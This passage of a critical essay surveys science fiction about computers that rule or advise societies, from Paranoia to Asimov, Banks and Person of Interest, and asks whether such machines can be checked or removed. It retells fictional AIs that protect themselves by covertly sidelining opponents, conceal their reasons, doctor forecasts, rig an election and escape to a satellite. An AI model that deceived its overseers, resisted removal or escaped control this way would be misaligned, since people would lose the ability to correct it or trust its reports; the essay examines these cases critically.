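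He therefore asks for a team of red-clearance Troubleshooters who know nothing about robots. If they happen to fix it, he is safe, and if they die trying, he can blame another department for the damage. He insults them repeatedly and gives them a single order, to fix the robot. Anyone who asks a question risks being reported to the Computer for insubordination and replaced by his next clone.

Before this meeting, the gamemaster has privately briefed each player according to the character's department or secret society:

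- The Armed Forces think the robot may have caused the accident, and want it as a weapon.
- Technical Services wants a report on it, and wants the research department to fail.
- The Humanists, Romantics and Frankenstein Destroyers want it destroyed at all costs.
- Corpore Metal wants to recruit it and free it from human domination.
- Pro Tech and the First Church of Christ Computer-Programmer warn their members to watch for saboteurs, such as anyone who suggests taking the robot apart to see what is wrong.

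Under the last warning, the only sensible way of repairing the robot counts as evidence of treason. A member of the Computer Phreaks has a code word that opens the secret files on robots, but using it alerts the Computer within five minutes that someone has opened them. The team then receives crates of old radiation shields, two fewer than there are Troubleshooters.

The robot turns out to be a fancy food freezer with the mind of a four-year-old. It has a damaged part that a skilled technician could easily replace.

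Everyone in this story acts on bad information, most of it from people protecting themselves. The Computer sets unreasonable production targets and habitually executes anyone who is reported. An honest official could have sent for a technician, but under these conditions lying is the safest course for George, and then for everyone under him.

### What the designers meant

Allen Varney, who wrote the 2004 edition, objected to adventures from the late 1980s and early 1990s in which the Computer set traps to kill its own agents. In *Paranoia RPG Returns in New Edition*, a discussion with players on Slashdot, Varney replied that the Computer "means well" and wants loyal Troubleshooters to thrive, but is "totally nuts" and finds treason where there is none. Costikyan seems to have agreed. *Paranoia XP Tabletop RPG 'Goes Gold'*, an announcement posted by Costik, describes a "well-meaning but deranged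 Computer" defending its citizens against real and imagined enemies.

Varney was right to care about this. A computer that kills people because it trusts a bad file and a frightened official resembles institutions that players already know, whereas a computer that just likes killing people is a monster, and players can learn only to avoid it.

Besides making a political argument, the designers wanted to capture the frantic and homicidal way in which Gelber, Goldberg and their friends already played *Dungeons & Dragons*, according to their notes in the 1984 box, as Grasso and MacDougall report them. Those players betrayed each other without a mad computer, so betrayal at the table is poor evidence of what such a computer would do to people. Players also have six lives and nothing to lose. One who replied to Varney recalled a convention game with a couple of dozen people, about eight of whom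 were dead within 45 minutes, before they had left the briefing room.

MacDougall thinks this kind of slapstick worked against the satire. That seems right, since players miss the point about the orders if they are laughing too hard to notice who wrote them.

Later editions moved back and forth between the two. The second edition (1987) simplified the rules and leaned towards comedy. The adventures that followed parodied films and television, and one storyline crashed the Computer and brought it back. Few people liked West End's third edition, which the company jokingly called the fifth.

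The 2004 edition offered three styles of play. Zap is a shooting match, Classic is the familiar comedy, and Straight is close to a serious dystopia. Sellar (2025) explains in *Reading Paranoia XP* that characters in Straight games can't kill each other on the flimsiest grounds. This changes the characters' incentives more than the tone. If informers need evidence, a false denunciation may hurt them more than it helps, and the characters can risk cooperating for a while.

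The same edition updated the satire with private firms, identity theft and weapons of mass destruction. Sellar preferred the old economy, in which everything was free and the Computer owned the means of production while its agents fought communism as the worst thing in the world. The old economy is certainly the better joke, but the new one suits the warning that people and errors hide behind the machine, because firms competing for the Computer's business give people new reasons to lie to it.

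A 2010 volume finally let players be High Programmers. The 2017 edition changed the cause of the Computer's madness. In Nicoll's account, the Computer has run for much longer than its makers intended, and various programmers have tried to repair it, some ignorantly and some maliciously. The madness comes mainly from an old error in the 1984 version, while people with access are more to blame in the 2017 version. In both, ordinary citizens can't tell whether the error or the people are responsible.

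### An error that nobody corrects

Gordon R. Dickson's "Computers Don't Argue" (1965) has no hidden rulers and is told entirely through letters and official forms. Walter Child returns a copy of Rudyard Kipling's *Kim* that he has paid for to his book club because half the pages are missing. The club sends him Robert Louis Stevenson's *Kidnapped*, which he never ordered, along with demands for payment. When he explains the mistake, the club's computer sends another bill.

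The debt goes to a collection agency and then to court. As the case passes from one set of records to another, the book's title is mistaken for a criminal charge, and Child is accused of kidnapping Robert Louis Stevenson. When officials check on the victim, they learn that Stevenson is dead, so the charge becomes murder and Child is sentenced to death. His lawyer gets a pardon from the governor, but it goes astray because somebody filled in the routing paperwork incorrectly.

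Each machine in this story does a small administrative job with the information it receives, and none of them rules anyone. The error enters when one office passes a record to another without the facts that explained it. Every later office treats the record as settled because checking it was someone else's job. Real tax and benefit systems have made errors of this kind.

Dickson's story is slightly implausible, because a judge would surely have noticed the victim's name. His more believable point is that each person in the chain can truthfully deny having done anything wrong, which gives them an even better excuse than a High Programmer, who has to lie.

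### Two rebels who change the records

In Poul Anderson's "Sam Hall" (1953), an American dictatorship keeps a file on every citizen in a huge computer nicknamed Matilda. Thornberg, the technician in charge of it, serves loyally enough until the police arrest a young relative for treason. He deletes the evidence that they are related, which protects only him. After seeing how easy that was, he invents a criminal called Sam Hall, after the murderer in an old ballad, and attributes an unsolved killing to him.

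The police start hunting for Sam Hall, and real rebels take up his name. Thornberg supplies more false evidence, including some against loyal officers, and the government arrests its own supporters. Its officials trust the records more than they trust people they have known for years.

The dictators and their police rule this society, and the machine only keeps their files. But they can't check those files without using the machine, so the man who maintains it has more power than they meant to give him. Thornberg uses that power against a tyranny, and most readers will be glad, but he also sends loyal officers to prison for things they didn't do. A technician who wanted to become a tyrant could use the same method just as well.

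John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) extends the idea from one computer to a network covering North America. The hero, Nick Haflinger, has run away from a secret government school for gifted children. His stolen code has such high priority that he can give himself a new identity and past over the telephone. Ordinary people can't even see what the network holds about them, although it affects their jobs and reputations.

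Officials and large companies rule Brunner's America, and they have an advantage because they know about other people's affairs while keeping their own secret. Haflinger releases a self-spreading program, which Brunner called a tapeworm, that makes the network reveal what the powerful have hidden. He ends the secrecy but leaves the computers running. He seems to have a clearer idea of what he objects to than Kirk, who destroys Landru without knowing whether services such as the sewers will keep working.

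The tapeworm is also one man's decision, imposed on a continent, and nobody can remove it without dismantling the network. Brunner chose secrets whose release helps the public. A real network would also hold medical files and the addresses of people hiding from violent husbands, and a program would have to tell these apart from secrets that hide wrongdoing.

### Hidden rulers

Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970) comes closest to the pure form of the warning. A computer beneath the Alps, called UniComp, runs the whole world. It assigns work and homes and decides who may marry and have children. People touch their bracelets to scanners to ask permission for almost everything, and monthly drug treatments keep them mild and grateful. They believe the machine has replaced politics.

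The hero, nicknamed Chip, gets his treatments reduced, begins to think for himself and eventually leads an attack on UniComp. Under the mountain he finds Wei, a founder of this society whom everyone believes long dead. Wei has extended his life by having surgeons attach his head to young bodies. He and a group of programmers live in luxury and decide what UniComp will do. This reverses the arrangement on Beta III, where the image of a man concealed a computer.

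UniComp appears to rule the society but only administers it. Wei also recruits rebels by offering anyone resourceful enough to reach the computer a place among the programmers, so the society keeps turning its most dangerous opponents into its rulers. Chip accepts and waits for a chance to blow up the computer.

Somebody has to set the machine's goals, as Wei could say in his defense, but that is a reason to tell people who sets them. He could also point out that his world has no war or hunger, but if the arrangement is as good as he thinks, he has little reason to let people believe he is dead.

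In the Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass* (2012), the Sibyl System scans people's minds in the street and calculates a crime coefficient, a number for how likely they are to break the law. The police carry guns that read this number. The trigger locks if the number is below 100, and the gun stuns from 100 and kills from 300. In the first episode, a kidnapped woman's number rises because she is terrified, and the gun begins to classify her as a threat.

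Sibyl is a network of more than two hundred human brains, though citizens think it is an impartial computer. The brains came from people whose numbers stayed low whatever they did, including some murderers. The system couldn't measure these people, so it made them part of itself. It defends this by arguing that people who lack ordinary feelings can judge everyone else from outside, without sympathy or prejudice.

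Wei stands behind his machine, but the brains in Sibyl are the machine, so exposing them would not leave an honest computer working. Their defence is also weak, because the test's failure to measure them shows that it is incomplete, not that they are qualified to judge everyone else. Inspector Akane Tsunemori learns the truth but keeps it secret, because the country depends on Sibyl and she expects chaos if people stop trusting it. Her reason is serious, but by staying silent she too protects the excuse the machine provides.

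### Would a machine without meddlers be better?

If people are the problem, the obvious remedy is to keep them away from the machine, so Wei would have no control room and Alpha Complex would have no High Programmers.

Alpha Complex would probably get worse without the High Programmers. They are corrupt, but only they could delete the file from 1957. In the 2017 edition, according to Nicoll, the Computer tries to repair itself but has to use its own faulty judgement to find the fault, and it concludes that its troubles come from sabotage, very likely by Communists. A fan-written variant, *Origins/Major Influence*, imagines Alpha Complex with no trained High Programmers left. Each part of the Computer decides that it is the one true Computer and the others are traitors. The variant is a joke, but it follows quite logically from the premise.

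The other stories make the same point. Child dies because no one meddles in time, and the dictatorship might have lasted for generations if Thornberg had not meddled.

Still, a sealed machine would sometimes be better, and a little arithmetic shows when. Let *e* be the chance that a rule in the machine is wrong. Let *c* be the chance that people with access correct a wrong rule, and *m* the chance that they spoil a right one. A sealed machine has a wrong rule with probability *e*. With people allowed in, the probability becomes:

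*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*m*

Suppose that people with access to the machine correct half of its wrong rules and spoil a tenth of its right ones. If 20% of the rules were wrong to begin with, these changes would lower the share to 18%, but if only 5% were wrong, they would raise it to 12%. The same meddling does more harm when the machine is better, so a defender of machine rule can fairly say that a good enough machine should be left alone.

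But *e* changes over time. The file from 1957 may have been reasonable then, but it became wrong as the world changed, and nobody corrects a machine that was sealed on the day it was finished. People outside also can't tell whether *e* is 5% or 20% unless somebody can examine the rules, and they have no reason to take the makers' word for it.

The figures for *c* and *m* depend on who has access and who is watching. High Programmers work in secret and answer to nobody, so they have ample opportunity to spoil good rules and little reason to correct bad ones. If they had to publish each change with a name and a reason, *m* would fall, because Alon-U would find it harder to slip in a self-serving program. *c* might rise, because people hurt by a bad rule would know what to complain about.

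Publishing a system's rules can help people defeat it. An enemy can study the rules for a missile defence, and criminals can study a tax office's rules for detecting fraud. This may justify letting a small group of inspectors see some rules that the public can't, provided that the programmers don't choose the inspectors.

It wouldn't have saved Walter Child either. The rules in his case may all have been sensible, but one record was wrong. He needed a person with the power to stop the execution until someone had read the file.

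## The case that machines would govern better than people

Many people handled Walter Child's case, and none of them saved him. Writers who defend machine rule start from failures like this. They argue that people govern badly for reasons elections can't fix. Rulers want to stay in power, so they reward their supporters and sometimes start wars. They favour their relatives and their own part of the country. Even an honest minister can't keep track of a whole economy, so food rots in one province while people go hungry in the next. A machine has no relatives to favour and no career to protect. With a good directive, it could weigh everyone's interests equally and do the calculations needed to manage an economy.

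This argument requires only that machines govern better than people, not that they govern perfectly. It is a fair objection to some warnings about machine rule, which compare it with freedom when the real alternative may be war.

Isaac Asimov wrote the best-known story in favor of government by machines in 1950. According to Googe (2017), he still believed, despite the Second World War, that technology could help people and even prevent conflict.

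### "The Evitable Conflict"

Asimov's story takes place in 2052, when four huge computers called the Machines, one in each region, manage the world's economy. They give advice but cannot enforce it. They also count as robots, so the Three Laws bind them.

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", "evitable" means avoidable. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, explains that every age has had a conflict that only force seemed able to settle, such as Catholics against Protestants or capitalism against communism. He says force never settled them, and each faded as conditions changed, only for another to take its place. Byerley thinks the Machines have ended this pattern by abolishing shortages and unemployment. His history supports that conclusion less than he supposes, because the earlier conflicts faded without any Machines.

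Small errors have occurred lately. A company called World Steel has made 20,000 tons too much steel, and Byerley has toured the regions to ask about other errors.

| Region | People | What went wrong | Who lost by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 1.7 billion | A food plant laid off workers, and an iodine plant failed | Rama Vrasayana, who ran the iodine plant |
| Tropic | 500 million | A cave-in made the Mexican Canal two months late | Francisco Villafranca, the engineer |
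| European | 300 million | The Almaden mines produced too little mercury | Consolidated Cinnabar, the company that ran them |
| Northern | 800 million | Its leader reports nothing | Nobody |

The regional leaders aren't worried. The Eastern leader points out that waste is still below a tenth of 1% of output, though in the Machine's first years it was nearer a thousandth of 1%. The Northern leader, Hiram Mackenzie, insists that nobody can feed a Machine false data, because it rejects anything that conflicts with the data it already has. He says it would not give an answer if the data put Iowa's average July temperature at 57 degrees Fahrenheit.

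Byerley notices that the people who lost out have links to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. Deseret News (2026) describes it as "an activist group that seeks to take back the power". This makes it sound more popular than it is, since its members in Asimov's story are mostly powerful men, such as factory heads, who dislike taking a computer's orders. Byerley concludes that these members receive correct advice and ignore it, hoping to discredit the Machines. He plans to outlaw the Society and make everyone who applies for an executive or technical job swear that they don't belong to it.

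Byerley rules out tampering with the Machines, and the rest of the story depends on everyone agreeing that they work perfectly. Some summaries get this wrong, including COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*, which says he suspects the Society of tampering with them.

### Susan Calvin's guess

Byerley takes the problem to Susan Calvin, an expert on how robots think. She tells him that nothing is wrong, and reasons like this:

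1. The Machines make no mistakes, and nobody can feed them false data.
2. When an executive ignores a Machine's advice, the Machine treats this habit as more data. It slants its next answer so that his disobedience produces the right result.
3. So neither error nor disobedience explains what happened, and the Machines must have intended it.
4. The Machines work for everyone, so for them the First Law forbids harm to humanity rather than to each human being.
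5. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and losing the Machines would disrupt the economy more than anything else.
6. So the Machines must protect themselves, and they are easing their opponents out of positions of influence.

The second step has a gap, because a Machine can't allow for an executive's habit of disobeying until he has disobeyed. An executive who had always obeyed could still cause trouble the first time he didn't.

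The first step in the argument is a bigger problem because it depends on Vincent Silver, the research director at the company that makes the Machines, who admits that no human being can check them. Engineers designed a brain that helped to design a better one, and the Machines are the result of ten such rounds. When Byerley asked a Machine about the steel, it answered, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin thinks the Machine has an explanation but won't give it because the truth would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy.

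At least two other explanations fit what Byerley knows:

| Explanation | Why Society members did badly | Why the Machine wouldn't explain |
|---|---|---|
| The Machines are removing opponents | They were the targets | The truth would make people unhappy |
| Members ignore good advice | Worse choices bring worse results | It knows what it advised, but not what they did |
| One Machine is faulty and misleads the others | Coincidence | It can't detect the fault |

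Calvin raises the third possibility herself early in the conversation and drops it only because Silver has ruled out faults.

The four errors could all have hit Society members by coincidence, because Byerley says at the start that there are more errors than the ones he has listed. Suppose that one senior manager in twenty belongs to the Society. The chance that four unrelated errors would all hit members is then one in 160,000, but if there were eighty errors in all, about four would be expected to hit members by chance. Byerley never counts the errors that hurt everyone else.

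Calvin's one prediction is that Byerley will run into trouble at every turn if he tries to ban the Society. This is a poor test, because banning a club of powerful men would be difficult anyway. Villafranca offered a better one when he said he had followed the Machine exactly and that its answer had been different the first time. Nobody in the story looks for a surviving copy of that first answer, which would show whether he had disobeyed, though not whether the Machine had deceived him or malfunctioned.

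### If Calvin is right

If Susan Calvin is right that the Machines in Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" deliberately sideline their opponents, they are much gentler than VIKI in the film *I, Robot*, which also puts humanity above individuals. Vrasayana, one of the people they sideline, ends up in a job with less pay and less responsibility. Byerley, a decent human politician, was about to ban the opponents' association and require an oath from anyone taking an executive or technical job. The story's best argument for the Machines is that they treat their opponents less harshly than he would have.

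The Machines' conduct is not entirely defensible. The cave-in could have killed people, though it seems to have killed nobody. If Calvin is right, Villafranca was also telling the truth, but his superiors took him for a bad engineer making excuses. He quit, and nobody will ever clear his name, because doing so would reveal what the Machines are doing.

Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had any, because it was always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces that it didn't understand. She exaggerates, because people could study those forces and resist them, and the Tropic region had just wiped out the tsetse fly. Unlike the weather, the Machines also hide their reasons to spare people's feelings.

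Calvin adds that the Machines may be leading humanity towards farming, giant cities, a caste system or anarchy, and may prefer not to tell people which. Byerley calls this horrible, while Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. The Machines have made sure that neither can find out whether to trust them. If Calvin is right, the Machines rule humanity, although they are officially only advisers.

Calvin believes that Byerley, the one official who worried about the Machines, was himself a robot passing as a man. He had his body destroyed at death so that no proof would survive.

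### A man who switched the machine off

Asimov returned to the subject in *The Life and Times of Multivac*, which The New York Times commissioned and published in 1975. In an introduction, he wrote that the argument about man and machine is clearer when it is set centuries ahead, with few people left and an enormously powerful machine.

Five million people have survived a series of catastrophes. They live long, comfortable lives while robots do the work. People need permission from Multivac, the computer in charge, to have a child or choose an occupation. Multivac also acts as judge. When Simon Hines tries to smash one of its outlets, it bars him from all work for two years. Ronald Bakst's friends stop speaking to him after he gives evidence against Hines.

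Those friends include fourteen self-appointed opponents of Multivac who call themselves the Congress. They can say whatever they like because Multivac punishes only acts, and "talk was unimportant" to it (*The Life and Times of Multivac*, reprinted in *Creative Computing*, 1976). This tolerance is generous but also rather insulting, since Multivac allows any opinion because none can affect it.

Bakst and his former partner, Noreen, argue about whether they need Multivac. He says people now live long, secure and happy lives, and she answers that they live "worthlessly". She doesn't want the twentieth century back, but she thinks people have learned their lesson and could direct the robots themselves, badly at first and then better. When he says they can choose their work, she replies that they can choose only work that doesn't matter.

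Bakst turns out to have been on her side. He has spent years winning Multivac's trust, and he gives it a mathematical problem about breeding a more contented humanity. The problem absorbs so much of its attention that it barely guards itself. Bakst pulls a joint loose at the one junction whose failure will bring down the whole network, and Multivac burns out. He tells the Congress that they are free, and they stare at him without a word. He asks, "Isn't that what you want?"

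Even Multivac's sworn enemies stay silent instead of cheering, which is some evidence in its favor. But the silence lasts only a few seconds, and they may be frightened rather than sorry. Nobody asked the other five million people, who may have liked Multivac very much.

Multivac's job is to make people happy, so Bakst baits it with the prospect of people who would be happier under its rule, and it can't resist. A machine that aims at contentment can succeed by improving people's lives or by breeding people who don't complain. Dubarle had a similar fear in 1948, that a government would make people predictable to suit its machine.

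### Who decides things in the Culture

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks made the longest and most cheerful case for life under machines. His series of novels beginning with *Consider Phlebas* (1987) is about the Culture, a civilisation of some thirty trillion people. Most live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across. Conscious computers called Minds, which are far more intelligent than any person, run the Orbitals and the larger starships. According to Fetlińska, the Minds talk to citizens through terminals and avatars that look human or robotic.

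Banks described the Culture's government in *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), an essay that circulated on an internet discussion group. The division of labour is roughly this:

- A computer at the centre of each Orbital, often a Mind, runs or helps to run transport, manufacturing, repairs and communications.
- Anyone can call a vote on any issue at any time. Everyone whom the result may affect, human or machine, has one vote.
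- That computer usually carries out the decision. People take turns as liaison officers but have little power.
- Votes count for less aboard a starship, though even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when passengers want more parkland or a detour to see a supernova.
- There are no laws. Rude people stop getting invitations. A murderer gets an offer of treatment and a slap-drone, a machine that follows him for life to make sure he never kills again.

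The biggest vote the essay describes was on war with the Idirans, a religious and expansionist species. Ships and habitats voted separately, and the minority declared itself neutral and split off as the Peace faction. Millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals belong to it long afterwards.

Individuals can leave too, but they lose access to the Culture's technology if they move to another civilisation. Contact, the organisation that deals with other societies, watches to make sure the newcomer doesn't start with too great an advantage. A habitat in the Peace faction kept its machinery, so in practice leaving is much easier with a Mind than without one.

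### Why Banks thought coercion would be pointless

States coerce people partly to make them work and partly to protect property. Neither reason applies in the Culture, where machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery and nobody steals because goods are free. In an interview published by Roberts (2014), Banks said that people there work for fun or for the challenge, not because they would otherwise starve.

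Banks's second reason is that space makes rebellion easy. An army can surround a town, but a self-sufficient ship can leave. A government that destroys the ship loses whatever it hoped to gain by controlling it. Banks also argues that repression tends to create more rebels than it kills, so a state that kills a hundred may have two or three hundred by the evening.

People's free choices also show where a society has gone wrong. People in the Culture can change sex in about a year. If one sex had a better life, more and more people would change to it, until society had to deal with the unfairness. If most people chose to spend their lives on drugs, everyone would know that ordinary life needed improving. A government that watches such choices needs to give far fewer orders.

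Abundance would probably remove most reasons for coercion, but not all. Someone who has plenty can still kill out of jealousy, which is why Banks needed the slap-drone, even though he writes that "nothing in the Culture is compulsory". People can also want the same unique thing. One reader of the novels recalls that in *Look to Windward* (2000) two groups argue for centuries about whether to build a gigantic cable-car system, a dispute that abundance can't settle.

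Banks thought a planned economy could beat the market, but only with the "continual, intimate and decisive participation of the mass of the citizenry". But in the novels, as UnHerd describes them, the Minds run the economy entirely and people are "bit-players". Banks says that the Culture has gone beyond planning and that its economy is hardly worth discussing separately. That may be true when everything is free, but it means that the participation he called vital has disappeared from the part of government where he most wanted it.

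### Horza's objection

Banks put the case against the Culture in his first novel about it. The main character, Horza, fights for the Idirans. He tells a Culture agent, "You're ruled by your machines," and calls her civilisation an evolutionary dead end. The Idirans kill enormous numbers of people, but he thinks they are at least on the side of life. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) calls him a defector from the Culture, but he never belonged to it, which weakens his testimony about life there.

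Banks answers him mainly through the plot. An Idiran, supposedly his ally, fatally wounds him, and the Culture agent carries him back to the ship and tries to save him, but he dies before she can get the medical kit, as Reactor recounts. Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) concludes that he was always on the wrong side. "The side of life" is a poor description of the Idirans, who started a war that killed more than 851 billion.

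Horza's objection to the Culture doesn't depend on the Idirans, and he could be right even though they are terrible allies. He objects that people in the Culture have handed over their future to something that isn't human, and may not be able to take it back. A passage from the novel, quoted in SuperSummary's *Consider Phlebas*, partly supports him. In it, the Culture bet on machines because they were more rational, which left people free for sports, romance and dead languages. That list leaves out politics, so it won't reassure anyone who thinks politics is one of the things that matter in life.

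Banks told Roberts that he had tried very hard to make the Culture look like the villain at the start, but that he really agreed with it. He also thought its mistakes counted in its favour. In *Look to Windward*, the Culture's interference has helped to cause a civil war among the Chelgrians, another species. Banks pointed out that the Culture admits this and becomes more cautious. Most governments do neither, although the Culture's caution comes only after Chelgrians have died.

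### Are the citizens pets?

In *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, Boris the Brave (2025) reads the series against its author's wishes. The essay describes a society in which Minds stay in power through strength and monitoring while people live like pampered pets. This is close to a surveillance state, though the essay doesn't use that phrase.

The essay's main evidence is how alike the citizens are. Trillions of people from several species share nearly the same values, and none of them raises an army of clones, although the technology exists. Boris the Brave infers that the Minds must have shaped them, probably through their genes, and also points out that Minds occasionally turn dangerous and that other Minds destroy them. The Minds therefore can't guarantee each other's good behaviour, but they deter rebellion because a rebel would lose.

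The second point is a good one. The first depends on Boris the Brave's rule, stated in a footnote, of treating everything in the novels as fact and ignoring the needs of the story. Under that rule, whatever Banks left out becomes evidence of a cover-up. The Culture may have no clone armies because Banks didn't want to write about them. The claim that disagreements never threaten to destabilise the Culture also overlooks the Peace faction, which took hundreds of Orbitals with it.

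Some readers who replied to *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* accepted much of its description of the Culture but still defended the society. One argued that any society must keep some of its values fixed, or someone will eventually start a cult devoted to killing everyone else. The same reader wrote that anyone whose life depended on beating Garry Kasparov at chess would let a computer choose the moves.

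The comparison works for chess because the player and the computer have the same goal, which is to win. Much of politics is about which goals to pursue. A computer could work out the cheapest way to build the cable-car system, but one side's love of cable cars isn't a miscalculation it could correct. The Culture's votes are supposed to settle such questions. Banks never describes what would happen if a Mind refused to carry out a vote, and an individual citizen has no obvious way to force it to. Other Minds could, so the power to override a Mind belongs to the machines.

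John C. Wright's Golden Age novels offer another reply by describing a different machine utopia. Its ruling intelligences prevent violence and protect property, but refuse to save people from themselves. Citizens may ruin their own minds, and a character who spends everything he has on a delusion starves. Wright's machines avoid the paternalism that bothers critics of the Culture, but the result is frightening in a different way. Like the Culture's machines, they are not neutral, since letting people harm themselves is also a policy.

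### What technology billionaires take from Banks

Some people who build real AI admire the Culture. Boucher and McAvan list Elon Musk, who has called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described, as well as Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some of them would have surprised Banks, who told Roberts that he pretty much despised American libertarianism. He asked which part of having no money or private property the Culture's libertarian admirers had missed.

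Boucher and McAvan argue that the novels are useful to such readers because they promise abundance later in return for disruption now. Boucher and McAvan pay particular attention to Special Circumstances, the branch of Contact that spies, cheats and occasionally kills to improve other societies. In *The Player of Games* (1988), it manipulates a champion game player into helping bring down a cruel empire. Someone who already believes he is building paradise might take this as a licence to ignore objections. Boucher and McAvan think such a reader misses the irony, because Banks lets the Culture's good intentions look sinister too.

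They show convincingly that powerful people like these books, but have much less evidence about what those people learned from them. Musk named his family office after the novel *Excession*, and they conclude from this that he sees himself as a superior intellect manipulating everyone else for a goal only he can see, but he may just have liked the book. They also quote Banks's description of people as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites" as if it applied to everyone in the Culture, when he was writing about people aboard starships, which don't need a crew.

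Banks never explained how the Culture came about, which is a better reason for caution. In his essay he says only that its formation was more troubled than its later manner suggests, and he told Roberts that he had never worked out the history. So the novels can't show that any particular hardship today leads to abundance. Also, nobody in the Culture owns a Mind, so a company that controlled one would be closer to what Wiener feared, a small group using a machine to govern everyone else, than to anything Banks recommended.

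### Two milder defences

Other novelists of the 1970s defended secret help from machines without recommending that machines rule. In Frederik Pohl's *Man Plus* (1976), American scientists rebuild an astronaut's body so that he can live on Mars, because computer forecasts suggest that a colony is the best hope of surviving a coming war. The narrators turn out to be the world's computers, which have become conscious and doctored the forecasts. A war would destroy the computers too, so their interests mostly coincide with humanity's. Self-interest is a more believable reason for them to help people than a law of robotics, but it lasts only as long as they need people.

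Algis Budrys kept a human being in charge in *Michaelmas* (1977). Laurent Michaelmas, a famous television journalist, secretly guides world affairs with the help of Domino, a computer intelligence that can enter almost any network. Michaelmas supplies the judgement, and the two keep the peace rather well, partly because Budrys made him wise and modest. But nobody elected Michaelmas, and if he lost those qualities, the public would not know whom to blame.

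### What a defender has to assume

Someone who wants a machine to govern, rather than just to advise, has to assume all of the following:

- Its makers gave it a good directive, including a fair way to weigh one person's interests against everyone else's.
- It will keep to that directive after it has redesigned itself many times.
- It will serve people as they are, and not breed or train them to be easier to please.
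- It can predict what its decisions will do, even though people react to them.
- Nobody controls it in secret.
- People can check these things without taking the machine's word for them.
- If it goes wrong, people can overrule it or leave without losing nearly everything.
- The change to machine rule will not cost more lives and freedom than it saves.
- It will govern better than people would with an equally good machine as their adviser.

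## How machines come to power in these stories, and whether they can be removed

Defenders of machine rule usually want people to agree to it first. Agreement would answer much of the objection to Colossus, which took power with missiles. But few people in these stories could later remove the machine if it governed badly.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom once to give it up for good. A vote for a machine that no later vote can remove has the same defect. It also binds people born later, such as the Betans who lived under Landru thousands of years after its rule began.

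A defender of machine rule could point out that ordinary governments don't let an individual withdraw consent either. Someone who dislikes parliament still has to pay taxes. But enough voters acting together can replace a parliament, usually without a war or a famine. A ruling machine meets the same standard if a majority can later decide to remove it and do so without unbearable harm. Whether they can depends a good deal on how the machine came to power.

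### An election with one voter

In Isaac Asimov's "Franchise" (1955), the United States still holds elections, but only one person votes. Norman Muller, a shop clerk in Indiana, learns that the computer Multivac has picked him as the voter for 2008 because he is the most representative person in the country that year. Officials attach instruments that record his heartbeat and brain waves, then ask him Multivac's questions. One is about the price of eggs, but none is about whom he wants as president. Multivac combines his reactions with its other data to work out who has won.

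Muller's father-in-law, who remembers when everybody voted, explains that computers first forecast results from the early returns, then from fewer and fewer votes, until one was enough. Asimov was extending what his readers had seen on election night in 1952, when a UNIVAC computer forecast Dwight Eisenhower's landslide for the broadcaster CBS from a small share of the count.

Muller's answers can only adjust a forecast that Multivac has nearly finished. In a close race, the standard error of a random sample of *n* voters is about 50/√*n* percentage points, which is 1.6 points for 1,000 voters, 5 points for 100 and 50 points for one. Muller is therefore worthless as a sample, and almost all the information must come from Multivac's records.

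Even if Multivac forecast a vote perfectly, voters would lose the ability to check the result. With an ordinary count, they can inspect the ballots and demand a recount, but nobody can recheck Multivac's reasoning, so a loser who suspects a mistake can only consult the winner's machine.

Multivac, in Isaac Asimov's "Franchise", is the easiest of these machines to remove, because people run the government between elections and the country could return to ordinary voting. Asimov suggests that hardly anyone wants to. Norman Muller, the single voter Multivac selects, dreads the job beforehand, but by the end he is proud that the nation has exercised its free vote through him.

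### One task at a time

Hannes Alfvén, a Swedish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1970, published *The Tale of the Big Computer* in Swedish in 1966 under the name Olof Johannesson. Its narrator writes a history from the far future and treats humanity as the stage of evolution that prepared the way for computers. In this history, computers come to power without seizing anything. People give them the calculations and the records, then much of teaching and medicine, and finally administration, because running a modern society has become too complicated for human brains.

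Each transfer of work to a computer is sensible by itself and makes the next one easier, since a computer that already holds the tax records is the obvious place to put the pension records. Computers come to govern without anyone having to ask whether they should, because they are already governing by the time the question would make sense.

The same process makes the computer harder to remove. Suppose that every task it runs exchanges data with every other. Five tasks then have 10 connections between them, and 50 tasks have 1,225. Taking back one task means rebuilding four connections by hand if the computer runs five tasks, but 49 if it runs 50, with clerks who have never done the work. Real systems have fewer connections than this, but removal still gets harder as the computer takes on more tasks.

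Alfvén then has the whole system break down, and many people die because nothing else can feed them. Forster's underground city ends in much the same way, but Alfvén's survivors rebuild the computers, and the new ones need people even less. This is bleak but believable, because people who have just starved without computers are unlikely to try to do without them.

### A secret that nobody voted on

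In the American television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), Harold Finch builds a surveillance computer, the Machine, for the United States government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It monitors cameras, calls and messages to predict violence. Finch is afraid of what officials would do with it, so he seals it. The Machine gives them only a number that identifies a person, and they have to find out whether that person is a victim or a killer.

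Its rival, Samaritan, has no such limit. John Greer, who runs a private company, wants the government to connect Samaritan to its surveillance feeds. His company secretly builds up a violent group that opposes surveillance, then arranges a bombing and frames the group for it. Frightened officials approve the connection, believing they have acquired a tool. But when Samaritan asks Greer for his commands, he tells it that he is waiting for instructions from it.

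Samaritan later rigs an election for governor, and the only person who notices is a pollster who can't understand why his forecast was wrong. The public can't withdraw consent from a ruler it has never heard of. Officials did consent, but their consent is worth little because Greer created the emergency that persuaded them. Their consent would have been almost as flawed if he had played no part in the emergency, because people who agree to something in the week after a bombing seldom set a date for the agreement to end.

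Before Samaritan is connected, Finch's team finds that a single congressman may decide whether it comes into use, and that the Machine may want them to kill him. Finch refuses. Stopping Samaritan after it is connected does much more damage. Finch releases a virus that he expects to harm computers around the world and destroy his own Machine, but a copy of Samaritan still escapes to a satellite, where a copy of the Machine destroys it.

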